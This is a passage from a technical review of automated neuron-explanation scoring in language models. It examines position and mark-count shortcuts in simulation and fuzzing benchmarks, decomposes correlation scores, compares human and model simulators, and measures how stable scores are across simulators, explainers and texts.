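where $\pi$ is the share of tokens that are in the middle, here 1/17, and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the activations on middle tokens divided by their average. Neuronpedia stores 20 active and 5 inactive snippets for each feature. If all 20 peaks are equally high, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the rule scores 0.89. Real features give it a lower score because their peaks vary in height and other tokens are active too. In a smaller set of 50 features, the middle token accounted for 68 percent of the activation on average.

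On these snippets, across 49 features, the rule scored 0.720, Jev 0.478 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 0.386. Jev kept only about 6 percent of its score with a shuffled explanation, so its score depended on the explanations and apparently little on the position cue.

This problem comes more from the snippets than from Jev. There is little to lead a prompted simulator to predict activity in the middle of a text unless its solved examples suggest it. The comparison with the rule matters most for simulators fine-tuned on such snippets, like Chen's encoder.

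### Similar cues in fuzzing

Scorers can also do well on fuzzing, a test based on marked tokens that takes less compute, without reading the explanation. Chen measured performance by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of active texts that a scorer accepts and the share of inactive texts that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. On Neuronpedia's stored runs, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached 0.979, while the language models that had scored those runs reached 0.838.

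The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the software had instead marked the inactive snippets at random positions, the rule would reach 0.880 and beat the language models on only slightly more than half of the runs.

The number of marks is a more reliable cue because it doesn't depend on their positions. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, inactive snippets have random tokens highlighted in the same proportion as active ones, but Chen found an average of 3.6 marks on inactive snippets and 1.9 on active ones. The code bases the number of marks in an inactive snippet on the number of active tokens, whereas in active snippets it marks only tokens with at least 30 percent of the maximum activation. A rule that uses only the number of marks reached 0.969.

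Longer texts don't remove this cue. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token texts in which the peak can fall anywhere, which lowers the middle-token rule's score to 0.552. The counting rule still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, although this result covers only 12 features.

Chen found no sign that the language models follow the middle-token cue, but very few snippets could have revealed it. Each of three models judged 11 active snippets whose middle token had no mark, and accepted 9 or 10 of them. Chen also derived a remedy, which is to give each inactive text the marks of a randomly chosen active text of the same length. Rules that use only the marks would then do no better than guessing on average. Nobody seems to have tested scorers on such data.

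### Top texts listed first

OpenAI's texts don't have the position cue. A rule that predicts activity in the middle of each text scores 0.004 on the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. These texts have a different cue, which comes from mixing top texts with random ones.

OpenAI's files contain ten texts for each neuron, with the top five listed first. A rule that predicts 1 on every token of the first five texts and 0 on every token of the others scores 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. It scores higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen came up with the rule after seeing the data, which usually makes a result less convincing, but the rule is so simple that there was little to tune.

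GPT-4 had no access to the order of the texts, so it can't have used this rule. But the result shows that a predictor could score 0.160 just by identifying which texts contain activity, with no information about which tokens are active.

### Splitting a score into two parts

To separate these two abilities, each activation can be written as the average for its text plus the token's difference from that average. Chen uses a standard result to split the pooled correlation in the same way:

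$$r=\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\;r_w\;+\;\eta\,\hat\eta\;r_b$$

The first term is the within-text part, where $r_w$ is the correlation between the true and predicted differences from the text averages. The second term is the between-text part, where $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and predicted text averages, weighted by text length. The square of $\eta$ is the share of the variation in the true activations that comes from differences between text averages, and $\hat\eta$ is defined the same way for the predictions.

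The six-token example has two texts, "Our neighbours gathered" and "Mix together well". The true activations average 2 in the first text and 0 in the second. Simulator A's predictions average 4 and 0, and Simulator B's average 2.67 and 1.33.

The true differences from the text averages are −2, 2 and 0 in the first text and all 0 in the second. Simulator A's differences in the first text are −4, 5 and −1. Multiplying the two lists token by token and adding the products gives 8 + 10 + 0 = 18. The text averages contribute another 12, for the original total of 30. Dividing 18 and 12 each by the square root of 14 × 66 gives the two parts of A's score.

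| Predictor | Within-text part | Between-text part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 0.592 | 0.395 | 0.987 |
| Simulator B | 0.378 | 0.189 | 0.567 |
| True text averages only | 0 | 0.655 | 0.655 |

The last row shows an oracle, a predictor with access to the true answers. It predicts 2 on every token of the first text and 0 on every token of the second. It gives "neighbours" and "Our" the same value, but it still scores higher than Simulator B. Its score always equals $\eta$, and no predictor that gives every token in a text the same value can score higher.

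A simulator can also raise its score through the between-text part without getting better at choosing tokens. If Simulator B adds 2 to all three predictions for "Our neighbours gathered", its score rises from 0.57 to 0.71. It still ranks the tokens within each text in the same order, and the within-text part falls from 0.378 to 0.315.

On OpenAI's 400 neurons, the oracle scores 0.288 on average, higher than both GPT-4 and Jev, although it uses no information about individual tokens. The comparison isn't fair, since the oracle uses the true activations. But the oracle's result shows that a pooled score as high as GPT-4's or Jev's isn't enough to establish that a simulator can find the right tokens.

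### Where Jev's lead over GPT-4 comes from

Jev's average lead over GPT-4 on these neurons is 0.037. The within-text part contributes 0.010 of this and the between-text part 0.027, so almost three quarters of the lead comes from predicting which texts contain more activity.

| Quantity | Jev | GPT-4 | Neurons where Jev is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation within texts, $r_w$ | 0.165 | 0.143 | 242 of 400 |
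| Correlation between text averages, $r_b$ | 0.322 | 0.270 | 229 of 400 |
| Spread of predictions between texts, $\hat\eta$ | 0.393 | 0.296 | Not reported |

Jev does better than GPT-4 on both correlations, so it also has a small advantage in choosing tokens. But its predictions vary more from text to text, which gives the between-text correlation more weight in the score and the within-text correlation less.

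Predicting the right texts isn't necessarily a shortcut. With shuffled explanations, Jev's score on these neurons drops from 0.197 to 0.017, so it must be using the explanations to judge which texts are active. Given "phrases related to community", for example, a simulator could reasonably predict more activity in an article about a village fair than in a recipe. (Chen doesn't report a shuffled control for GPT-4, whose predictions come from OpenAI's published data.)

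An explanation that gives only the general topic of the top texts could earn much of the between-text part of the score, even if it doesn't identify which words activate the neuron. EleutherAI makes the related criticism that simulation favours broad explanations. With a broad explanation, a simulator could predict activity on the word "stop" in every context and get a high correlation, even if the feature responds to "stop" only in some of them.

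Reporting the within-text part next to the full score, as Chen recommends, would show this. Anyone who has kept the simulator's output can also calculate the within-text part for old results, without new predictions.

### Texts cut at random positions

To remove the position cue, Chen built a new set of scoring texts for 49 of the GPT-2 small features. For each feature, Chen took five places in ordinary web text where the feature was active and cut a 64-token passage around each, with the peak at a random position. Chen also added five random passages for nearly every feature. Chen had discarded a first version before any scoring because its peaks clustered near the ends of the passages.

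Activations for such texts also need to be computed with a special token at the start, as they are on Neuronpedia. When Chen left this token out, the recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's snippets had a median correlation of 0.082 with the stored ones. Including it raised the correlation to 0.978. GPT-2 produces extremely large internal values at the first position, and without the special token, these values fall on the first real word. The feature then appears to be active mostly on that word, whatever it is, and even a perfect explanation would score badly.

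On the finished texts, the position rules score almost nothing:

| Predictor | Mean score, 49 features |
|---|---|
| Jev, correct explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama 8B, correct explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama 8B, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Middle-token rule | 0.003 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Oracle: best position for each feature | 0.171 |
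| Oracle: true text averages | 0.166 |

Jev scored higher with the correct explanation than with a shuffled one on 46 of the 49 features, and Llama did so on 41, which is good evidence that both simulators use the explanations. The Llama result is especially useful because anyone can rerun it. Jev can't have memorized the activations, because Chen computed them for the first time for this study.

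On these texts, Jev's score also comes mostly from finding the right tokens within each text. This within-text part contributes 0.285, and the between-text part contributes 0.045. Jev scored higher than the oracle with the true text averages on 34 of the 49 features, and higher than the position oracle on 38.

Llama did not clearly beat the position oracle, scoring higher on only 25 features. This oracle uses the true activations to find the best position for each feature, and with so few texts it can get a fairly high score by luck. Suppose each of the five active passages has a single active token and all five are equally active. Marking the same position in all ten passages scores 0.13 if it hits one of these tokens and 0.28 if it hits two. Two or more of the five share a position about 15 percent of the time, so the oracle would average about 0.15 even with the active tokens at random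 positions. Llama's predictions are weak enough that one well-chosen position does about as well. Llama could still have used the explanations, and the shuffled control suggests that it did.

Jev scored lower on these texts than on Neuronpedia's snippets for 44 of the 49 features. The missing position cue may not be the reason, because the texts also differ from the snippets in length and composition, and Jev apparently made little use of the cue anyway.

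### Simulators of text classifiers

Some research on other kinds of explanation has found that some simulators make little use of the explanations they are given. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined its weaknesses. In this test, unlike in neuron simulation, the simulator predicts which label a text classifier gives to a whole text, such as "dentist" or "surgeon" for a short biography. The score is the share of labels it predicts correctly.

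In the fullest version of the test, the simulator receives a description of the task and 20 example texts with the classifier's labels. The examples come with explanations, such as lists of words that count for or against a label. The simulator then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts that come without explanations. The classifier is wrong on about half of the texts, so a simulator that always gives the true label should score about 0.5.

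The 2026 experiments used four simulators with at most 15 billion parameters each. Given only the task description and label names, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets, a score that requires matching at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors. For three of the simulators, the most helpful explanations typically added only 0.01 to 0.03 to the score. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower with explanations than without them.

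The clearest failure was on film reviews. Simulators given only the label names chose the correct label more than 90 percent of the time but matched the classifier on only about half of the reviews. They were labeling the reviews by their own judgment instead of predicting the classifier's output. *ConSim* had already found no reliable gain from explanations when GPT-4o-mini could see the real label names.

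A small gain can also mean that the explanations contained little useful information. In an earlier benchmark, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 predicted how smaller language models would answer yes-or-no questions without objectively correct answers. On average, none of the explanation methods tested led to better predictions than giving GPT-4 no explanations. But its predictions did improve when it received explanations known to be true, so it could use good explanations.

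*ConSim* also tried to make simulators rely on the explanations by replacing the label names with codes such as "Class_0". In the 2026 experiments, however, an "explanation" that only linked each code to its real name scored higher than every genuine method, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. Beating a control without explanations is therefore not enough if the explanation can leak part of the answer.

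Simulators seem less likely to bypass the explanation in this way when they simulate neurons. A simulator can often guess the label of a film review from the review alone, but it can't guess which words activate an unknown neuron without an explanation. Consistent with this, Jev and Llama scored near zero with shuffled explanations, though fine-tuned simulators could be an exception.

Sensitivity to the prompt is more likely to carry over. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues rewrote the prompt to put each example text next to its label and explanation, describe word importance verbally instead of with symbols, and ask for one prediction at a time instead of 20. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, scores rose on eight of the ten versions of the test and fell on one. The effect also varied between datasets. Of 60 combinations of dataset and test version, 26 improved, 7 got worse and the rest showed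 no significant change.

Changing only the prompt's wording also affected the scores. In one experiment, the prompt told the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree". This describes the task more accurately, but it generally lowered the scores. A clearer instruction may therefore not produce a better simulation, so the effect of new wording needs to be measured for neurons too.

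## Agreement with human readers and shared errors

A good explanation should let a reader predict when the neuron activates. The most direct test would have people make the predictions, but a simulator takes their place. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar substitution in research on other kinds of explanation, where simulatability originally measured how accurately people could predict a model's outputs from its explanations, and researchers later used a model in place of people.

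Collecting human predictions for a whole network would take too long. People would have to make about 197 million predictions to cover ten texts of 64 tokens for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. At one per second, this would take more than six years without a break. Mills and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard, but point out that developers who rely on it can't tune their methods automatically.

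### Preferences and ratings

OpenAI had contractors write and evaluate explanations for the 2023 project. One worry was steganography, which here means that an explanation predicts a neuron's activations through a hidden meaning that people wouldn't find. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI therefore tested whether people prefer higher-scoring explanations and found that they do.

This makes it unlikely that high scores come mostly from gibberish. But a person can tell which of two explanations fits a neuron better without being able to use it to predict the neuron's activation on every token, and may also favour the better-written one. The same caution applies to using human preferences to compare read-outs, as OpenAI did.

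Ratings also depend on what the raters see. For *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, people saw a text excerpt with its most active tokens and five explanations, each from a different prompt. The project page lists these explanations of one neuron, with ratings that appear to come from this evaluation:

| Explanation | Rating |
|---|---|
| "prepositions, specifically the preposition 'to'" | 4.8 |
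| "phrases with the word 'to' followed by a verb" | 4.0 |
| "phrases related to causality and connection between events or actions" | 3.0 |
| "words related to financial markets and economic conditions" | 1.4 |

An excerpt and its active tokens are enough to reject "financial markets" as an explanation. They are less useful for deciding whether the neuron responds to every "to" or only to a "to" before a verb, because that requires examples of "to" with no verb after it.

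*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes most human studies of neuron explanations for checking only whether an explanation matches the inputs that activate the neuron most. This measures recall, the share of the neuron's activity that the explanation covers, but ignores precision, the share of matching inputs that activate the neuron. If people and a simulator both work from a neuron's top texts, they can agree on an explanation that is much too broad.

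Some users of Neuronpedia, where people can write explanations and have them scored, have disagreed with the scores. One complained that the top-scoring explanation was "accurate by overgeneralizing". Another had written the top-scoring explanation for a neuron but thought someone else's was better. These are isolated comments, and some come from people comparing a rival's explanation with their own, so they don't show how often the score and human judgment disagree.

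### People as simulators

A few later studies had people use explanations to make predictions. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), which introduces a method for explaining SAE features, annotators read an explanation and two texts with similar meanings, only one of which activated the feature. They then chose the text they thought was more likely to activate it. With the best method's explanations, they averaged 43.67 out of 50, compared with about 25 for guessing. They would get the same score if they knew the answer about three quarters of the time and guessed otherwise.

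This test checks precision better than most, because the wrong text resembles the right one. It is also much easier than simulation, because the annotators knew that one of the two texts activated the feature and didn't have to say where or how strongly.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares people with a language model at explaining and simulating SAE features of a vision model. The language model worked from captions of the images. Its scores correlated with the human scores, and it did better overall on both tasks, but seven of the 16 people did better than the model at recognizing cases where the feature was inactive throughout. One of the comparisons covers only two features, so the size of the model's advantage is uncertain.

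If the simulator model can draw more from an explanation than a person can, its score overstates how useful the explanation is to people, so its better performance doesn't make it a better stand-in for them. Bills and colleagues avoid part of this problem by taking as their standard an idealized human who wouldn't get tired or lose track of a long text. But even this reader wouldn't share a model's peculiar associations between words.

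The correlation between the scores is also weak evidence, as it was for the human descriptions that Choi and colleagues scored, because some features are easier than others for any reader. And two readers can get the same score with very different predictions. If both score $r$ on the same texts, the correlation between their predictions can lie anywhere in the range

$$2r^2-1\;\le\;\operatorname{corr}(s_1,s_2)\;\le\;1$$

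where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two sets of predictions. At a score of 0.9, the predictions must have a correlation of at least 0.62. At 0.5, the correlation could be as low as −0.5. Most neuron scores are lower still, so even a simulator that matched people's scores exactly might be interpreting the explanations differently.

### Literal and generous readers

EleutherAI illustrates the bias toward broad explanations with a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. A reader who takes the narrow explanation literally predicts activity only after "don't", while one who treats "don't" as an example of a negation also predicts it after "won't".

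Suppose the scoring set has ten texts of 64 tokens. Each of the five top texts contains one active "stop", three of them after "don't" and two after "won't", all equally strong. The five random texts don't contain the word. If both the activations and the predictions take only two values, the correlation becomes

$$r=\frac{NO-TP}{\sqrt{T(N-T)\,P(N-P)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens, $T$ the number that are active, $P$ the number predicted to be active and $O$ the number in both groups. For the literal reader, $N$ is 640, $T$ is 5, and $P$ and $O$ are both 3. The score is 1,905 divided by 2,463, or 0.77.

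The last column below replaces the random texts with five that each contain a different use of "stop", such as "bus stop".

| Explanation and reading | Random texts without "stop" | Texts with other uses of "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "The word 'stop'" | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| "'Stop' after 'don't'", literal | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| "'Stop' after 'don't'", generous | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With random texts, the broad explanation gets a perfect score, although most occurrences of "stop" don't activate the feature. The narrow explanation is closer to the truth but scores lower unless the simulator interprets it loosely. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, the five random texts will contain it only about 3 percent of the time, so they will rarely lower the broad explanation's score.

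The generous reader happens to be right about this feature, but it would still score 1.00 if the feature responded only after "don't". All the top texts would then contain "don't stop", and the random texts would hardly ever contain "won't stop". Scoring on top and random texts therefore does little to penalize a simulator that interprets an explanation too broadly, but it can heavily penalize one that interprets it too narrowly.

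EleutherAI thinks detection and fuzzing have a similar bias toward recall, because randomly chosen counterexamples are a weak test of precision. The problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific. OpenAI's team noticed the problem early. In their paper's credits, Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and being the first to notice that the explanations were too broad.

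One remedy is to choose harder counterexamples. EleutherAI tried using texts that activate features with similar directions in the SAE as counterexamples. It also tried generation scoring, in which a model reads the explanation and writes ten texts that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations, the model's texts did not activate it. Generation scoring can expose a broad explanation, but the result depends on the model that writes the texts. Given the explanation "the word 'stop'", a model that wrote only "don't stop" would make this broad explanation look perfect, while a model that wrote poor examples could make a good explanation fail.

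### When explainer and simulator share an error

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng recommend using separate models for explaining and simulating. If one model did both, its explanations could score well even if they were written in a code that people can't interpret, or if the model used a word in the same wrong sense in both steps.

For example, a model might confuse "leporid", which means an animal of the rabbit and hare family, with "leopard". It might then explain a neuron that responds to leopards as "leporids", simulate activity on leopards, and give the explanation a high score. Someone who knows the word would predict activity on rabbits. Human raters would probably reject an explanation written in an obvious code, but this one looks normal, so they might accept it unless they checked it against the neuron's activations.

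A different simulator helps only if it doesn't make the same error. Jev's scores with GPT-4's explanations at least make it unlikely that those explanations depend mainly on a code that only GPT-4 can decode.

Oikarinen and Weng want a simulator that can apply any concept to any image, differs from the explainer and makes predictions like a person's. For neurons in image classifiers, they use SigLIP, a type of model that represents images and phrases as lists of numbers and compares them. The explainer and the simulator are different SigLIP models. To estimate the probability that image $x$ contains concept $c$, the simulator computes

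$$P(c\mid x)=\sigma\big(a\,E_T(c)\cdot E_I(x)+ab\big)$$

where $E_T(c)$ represents the phrase, $E_I(x)$ represents the image, and $\sigma$ is a curve that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the same for all concepts. Oikarinen and Weng chose them to make the probabilities fit the labels of a standard image collection, including labels for broader categories.

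The explanation itself is a list of concepts $c_i$ with weights $w_i$, and the predicted activation is their weighted sum:

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x)$$

One explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If the simulator gives an image probabilities of 0.05 for snowmobile, 0.9 for ski and 0.1 for sled, these three terms add up to 2.68.

With the formula, the simulator doesn't have to weigh skis against sleds, interpret "especially" or convert a vague resemblance into a number from 0 to 10. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and a person could replace the model's probabilities with their own.

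The simulator still determines which images count as sleds. It may recognize common objects reliably but fail on "leporid", a category name that Oikarinen and Weng consider hard for simulators to understand. The constants fit the labelled concepts on average, so the probabilities for an unusual or abstract concept may be poor. The method also evaluates each image as a whole, so it is less suitable for neurons that respond to small details. In language, a weighted list of words couldn't express "'stop' after 'don't'" unless the whole phrase were one concept, and a model would then be needed again to interpret it.

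Broad explanations are less of a problem here because the scoring set contains no specially chosen top images. The main ImageNet experiments score each neuron on 10,000 randomly selected images. A set of that size should contain many images that match a broad explanation without activating the neuron.

Oikarinen and Weng also measured how much the relationship between explainer and simulator matters. Some of their explanations used concepts that the SigLIP explainer had detected, and others used human labels. They scored both kinds with the SigLIP simulator and then with CLIP, an older model from a different family:

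| Classifier | Simulator | SigLIP-based explanations | Label-based explanations | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.292 | 0.085 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 0.296 | 0.254 | 0.042 |
| ResNet-18 | SigLIP | 0.437 | 0.339 | 0.098 |
| ResNet-18 | CLIP | 0.315 | 0.282 | 0.033 |

All scores fell with CLIP, probably because it is a weaker simulator. The lead of the SigLIP-based explanations for ResNet-50 shrank to 0.042. It would have shrunk only to 0.074 if CLIP's weakness were the sole cause and lowered both kinds of score by the same proportion, so the SigLIP-based explanations apparently benefited from a simulator that represented concepts in a similar way. They still scored higher with CLIP, so they may really be better, although CLIP and SigLIP are similar enough to share some errors.

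The later paper *LINE* (2026), which introduces another method for explaining vision neurons, uses the same SigLIP simulator and Pearson correlation to compare its explanations with those of other methods. Using the same simulator makes results easier to compare across papers, but any systematic error in SigLIP will affect all those results.

### Testing high-scoring explanations without graded predictions

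Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons without asking a simulator for activation levels. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all the words and phrases that fit the explanation, and on nothing else. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 (about the top 0.6 percent) whose explanations had scored at least 0.8.

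For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. If the neuron's activation stayed at or below zero on the whole phrase, the explanation had made a false prediction. To find activity the explanation missed, Huang and colleagues searched a large body of text for sequences on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the explanation.

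Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, meaning that the neurons failed to respond to about a third of the phrases that fit their explanations, and about half of their activity was on text that didn't fit. For instance, a neuron explained as "days of the week" stayed inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence but activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The explanations were still far better than chance, with an average F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.56, compared with zero for randomly paired explanations.

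Explanations with such low precision can still get high simulation scores. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the error affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5 percent. The "stop" example shows the same weakness.

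Recall is low for a different reason, which is that the test counts any activation above zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on five of 640 tokens and 0.5 on another five. A simulator that correctly marks only the first five has a recall of 50 percent, yet its correlation with the true activations is above 0.99. Missing weak activity may be acceptable if an explanation is meant to cover only a neuron's strongest responses. The low precision is harder to excuse, since the neurons didn't respond even weakly to phrases that fitted the explanations.

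Across the 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. This is weak evidence about simulation scores in general, because all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation, and a correlation of −0.1 could easily arise by chance in a sample of this size. Selecting the highest scores out of 307,200 also favours explanations that scored well on their ten texts by chance. But the result suggests that an explanation scoring 0.95 is no more reliable than one scoring 0.82.

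Simulation scores also don't measure whether the model uses a neuron as its explanation suggests. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" while setting some neurons to the values they would have if the year were 2000. If those neurons carried the year, the model should answer 2001. Choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations and scores worked about as well as choosing them at random in most tasks. Choosing those whose activations best matched the relevant words worked much better. The explanations are only partly responsible, because no single neuron could change the model's answer in any of the tasks tried.

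Vague wording makes all such tests harder. More than 30 percent of GPT-4's explanations contain "related to", and others name a general category followed by "specifically" and a narrower one. A reader given "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" can't tell whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test, so their error rates apply to the clearer cases. A simulator, however, must give a number for every token, including the question mark.

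The errors that Huang and colleagues found could come from the explanations or from how GPT-4 applied them. If GPT-4 would have predicted activity on "2001", it applied the explanation as written, and the scoring texts did not expose the mistake. If it would have predicted activity only on "2000", it applied the explanation more narrowly than its wording, and a person who took the wording literally would make worse predictions than the score suggests. Running GPT-4 as a simulator on the sentences that fitted an explanation but left the neuron inactive would show which case is more common.

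## Whether changing the simulator changes the ranking

Many uses of simulation scores depend only on their order. Someone choosing between two explanations of a neuron only needs the better one to score higher, whether the scores are 0.40 and 0.30 or 0.25 and 0.15. Changing the simulator is therefore a more serious problem if it reverses the order of the scores than if it only changes their values.

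### Level and order

In this invented example, two simulators score the same two explanations of one neuron. The last two columns are alternative results for simulator 2.

| | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2, level changes | Simulator 2, order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Explanation B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| *Average* | *0.35* | *0.20* | *0.20* |

The average falls by 0.15 either way, so a paper that reports only averages can't show whether the order has changed.

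A simple model of the score separates the two effects:

$$\text{score}=\mu+\alpha_n+\beta_e+\gamma_M+\delta_p+(\gamma\delta)_{Mp}+(\alpha\gamma)_{nM}+(\alpha\delta)_{np}+(\beta\gamma)_{eM}+(\beta\delta)_{ep}+\varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The next four terms are the amounts that the neuron *n*, the explanation *e*, the simulator *M* and the prompt *p* each add or subtract. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, $(\beta\gamma)_{eM}$ is the extra amount that explanation *e* gets from simulator *M* in particular. The last term, $\varepsilon$, covers everything else, including the choice of texts and more complicated interactions.

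| Terms | Effect | What they harm |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma_M$, $\delta_p$, $(\gamma\delta)_{Mp}$ | Move all scores equally | Comparing averages between papers, counting scores above a threshold |
| $(\alpha\gamma)_{nM}$, $(\alpha\delta)_{np}$ | Favour some neurons | Ranking neurons, comparing layers |
| $(\beta\gamma)_{eM}$, $(\beta\delta)_{ep}$ | Favour some explanations | Choosing an explanation, comparing explainers |
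| $\varepsilon$ | Changes with the texts | Conclusions about a single neuron |

In the example where only the level changes, $\beta_e$ is 0.05 for A and −0.05 for B, and the interactions are zero. In the example where the order changes, $\beta_e$ is zero for both explanations. The interactions are 0.05 for A with simulator 1 and for B with simulator 2, and −0.05 for the other two pairs. The two explanations then have the same average score, and the simulator alone determines which one scores higher.

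An interaction can shrink the gap between scores without reversing their order. If a weak simulator multiplies every score by 0.7, as the noise formula predicts for some levels of noise, the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07 and A stays ahead. But the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from the variation between texts.

### Reliability with a fixed simulator

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben and colleagues, is the most extensive test of how stable scores are. They studied SAE features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features in each experiment. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations occur on texts that express the concept in its explanation.

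They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares the differences between features with the changes in each feature's own score from one condition to another:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If scores differ between features with a standard deviation of 0.2 and each feature's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the ICC is 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good.

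| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Source of the texts | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The simulator was Gemini Flash throughout, so these numbers don't measure the effect of changing it. Van der Ben and colleagues list this as a limitation.

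Simulation scores changed little when Gemini paraphrased the explanations, which suggests that its simulations depended more on the explanations' meaning than on their exact wording. But because Gemini both wrote the paraphrases and simulated the neurons, it may have produced wordings that it processes in the same way. Another simulator might process them differently.

The choice of explainer mattered more for individual features than for the average. On Pythia, explanations from Gemini Flash averaged 0.740 and those from GPT-4o-mini 0.753, yet the ICC was only 0.57. Similar averages can therefore hide large changes in individual scores. (The averages also give no sign that Gemini favoured its own explanations.)

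A low ICC doesn't always mean that the ranking has changed, because the versions of the ICC in the table are also sensitive to changes in the overall level of the scores. Suppose feature scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a second simulator scores every feature exactly 0.15 lower. The ranking stays the same, but the ICC falls to 0.47. A study that used the ICC to compare simulators would also need a rank correlation.

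### Why redrawing the texts had such a large effect

In the random-draw experiment, the explainer wrote a new explanation from each draw of 10 texts, taken from the 100 that most activated a feature. The new explanations were usually similar to the old ones. For one feature they were almost identical, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

The average scores in the five draws for Pythia were −0.12, 0.08, 0.21, 0.27 and 0.52. Luck with individual features can't explain this range, because averaging over roughly 240 features would leave a standard error of only about 0.02. Something must have raised or lowered the scores of many features together.

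Changes in the average score between draws explain part of the low ICC. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing these changes would raise the ICC from −0.02 to about 0.1. The ranking was also unstable, since the top ten features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random lists would, or less.

The prompt may be part of the problem. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the simulator as predicting an activation for every token, but the prompt they print calls for one number per text. If they ran it as printed, each score is a correlation over a handful of texts and doesn't measure whether the simulator can predict which tokens activate the neuron.

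Such a score would also be very noisy. If predictions and activations were unrelated, its standard deviation would be about 0.33 for 10 texts and 0.23 for 20. The scores within the five draws had similar standard deviations, between 0.21 and 0.35. This is a reason not to apply the near-zero ICC to token-level simulation, although it doesn't prove that the experiment used the printed prompt.

A prompt with one number per text could also help explain why whole draws scored high or low. If the software gave every feature texts of the same ranks in the same order, and Gemini tended to give earlier texts higher numbers, most scores would rise in one draw and fall in another. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check with the original outputs.

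Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from each part of the procedure. For simulation, the draw of texts accounted for about half, the source of the texts for almost 40 percent, and the explainer and the paraphrases for about 5 percent each. The type of SAE accounted for only 2 or 3 percent, so an apparent difference between two SAE types could easily come from a difference in procedure. However, these shares depend on the unusual results for the draws, and the statistical model used to estimate them has no interaction terms. In the model as written, the difference between two features is the same in every condition, so the model can't describe a change in ranking.

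### One simulator on two sets of texts

Chen kept the simulator and the explanations fixed and changed only the texts. Jev scored 49 SAE features on Neuronpedia's short snippets and on longer passages of web text. The average score was almost a third lower on the web passages, but the ranking of the features changed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (uncertainty range 0.53 to 0.87).

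Some of the disagreement is due to the limited number of texts. To estimate how much, Chen split each set of texts in half and compared the rankings from the two halves, which correlated at 0.93 for the snippets and 0.89 for the passages. Correcting the 0.73 for this random variation raises it to about 0.81. The type of text therefore seems to change the ranking somewhat, beyond what a different sample of the same type would do.

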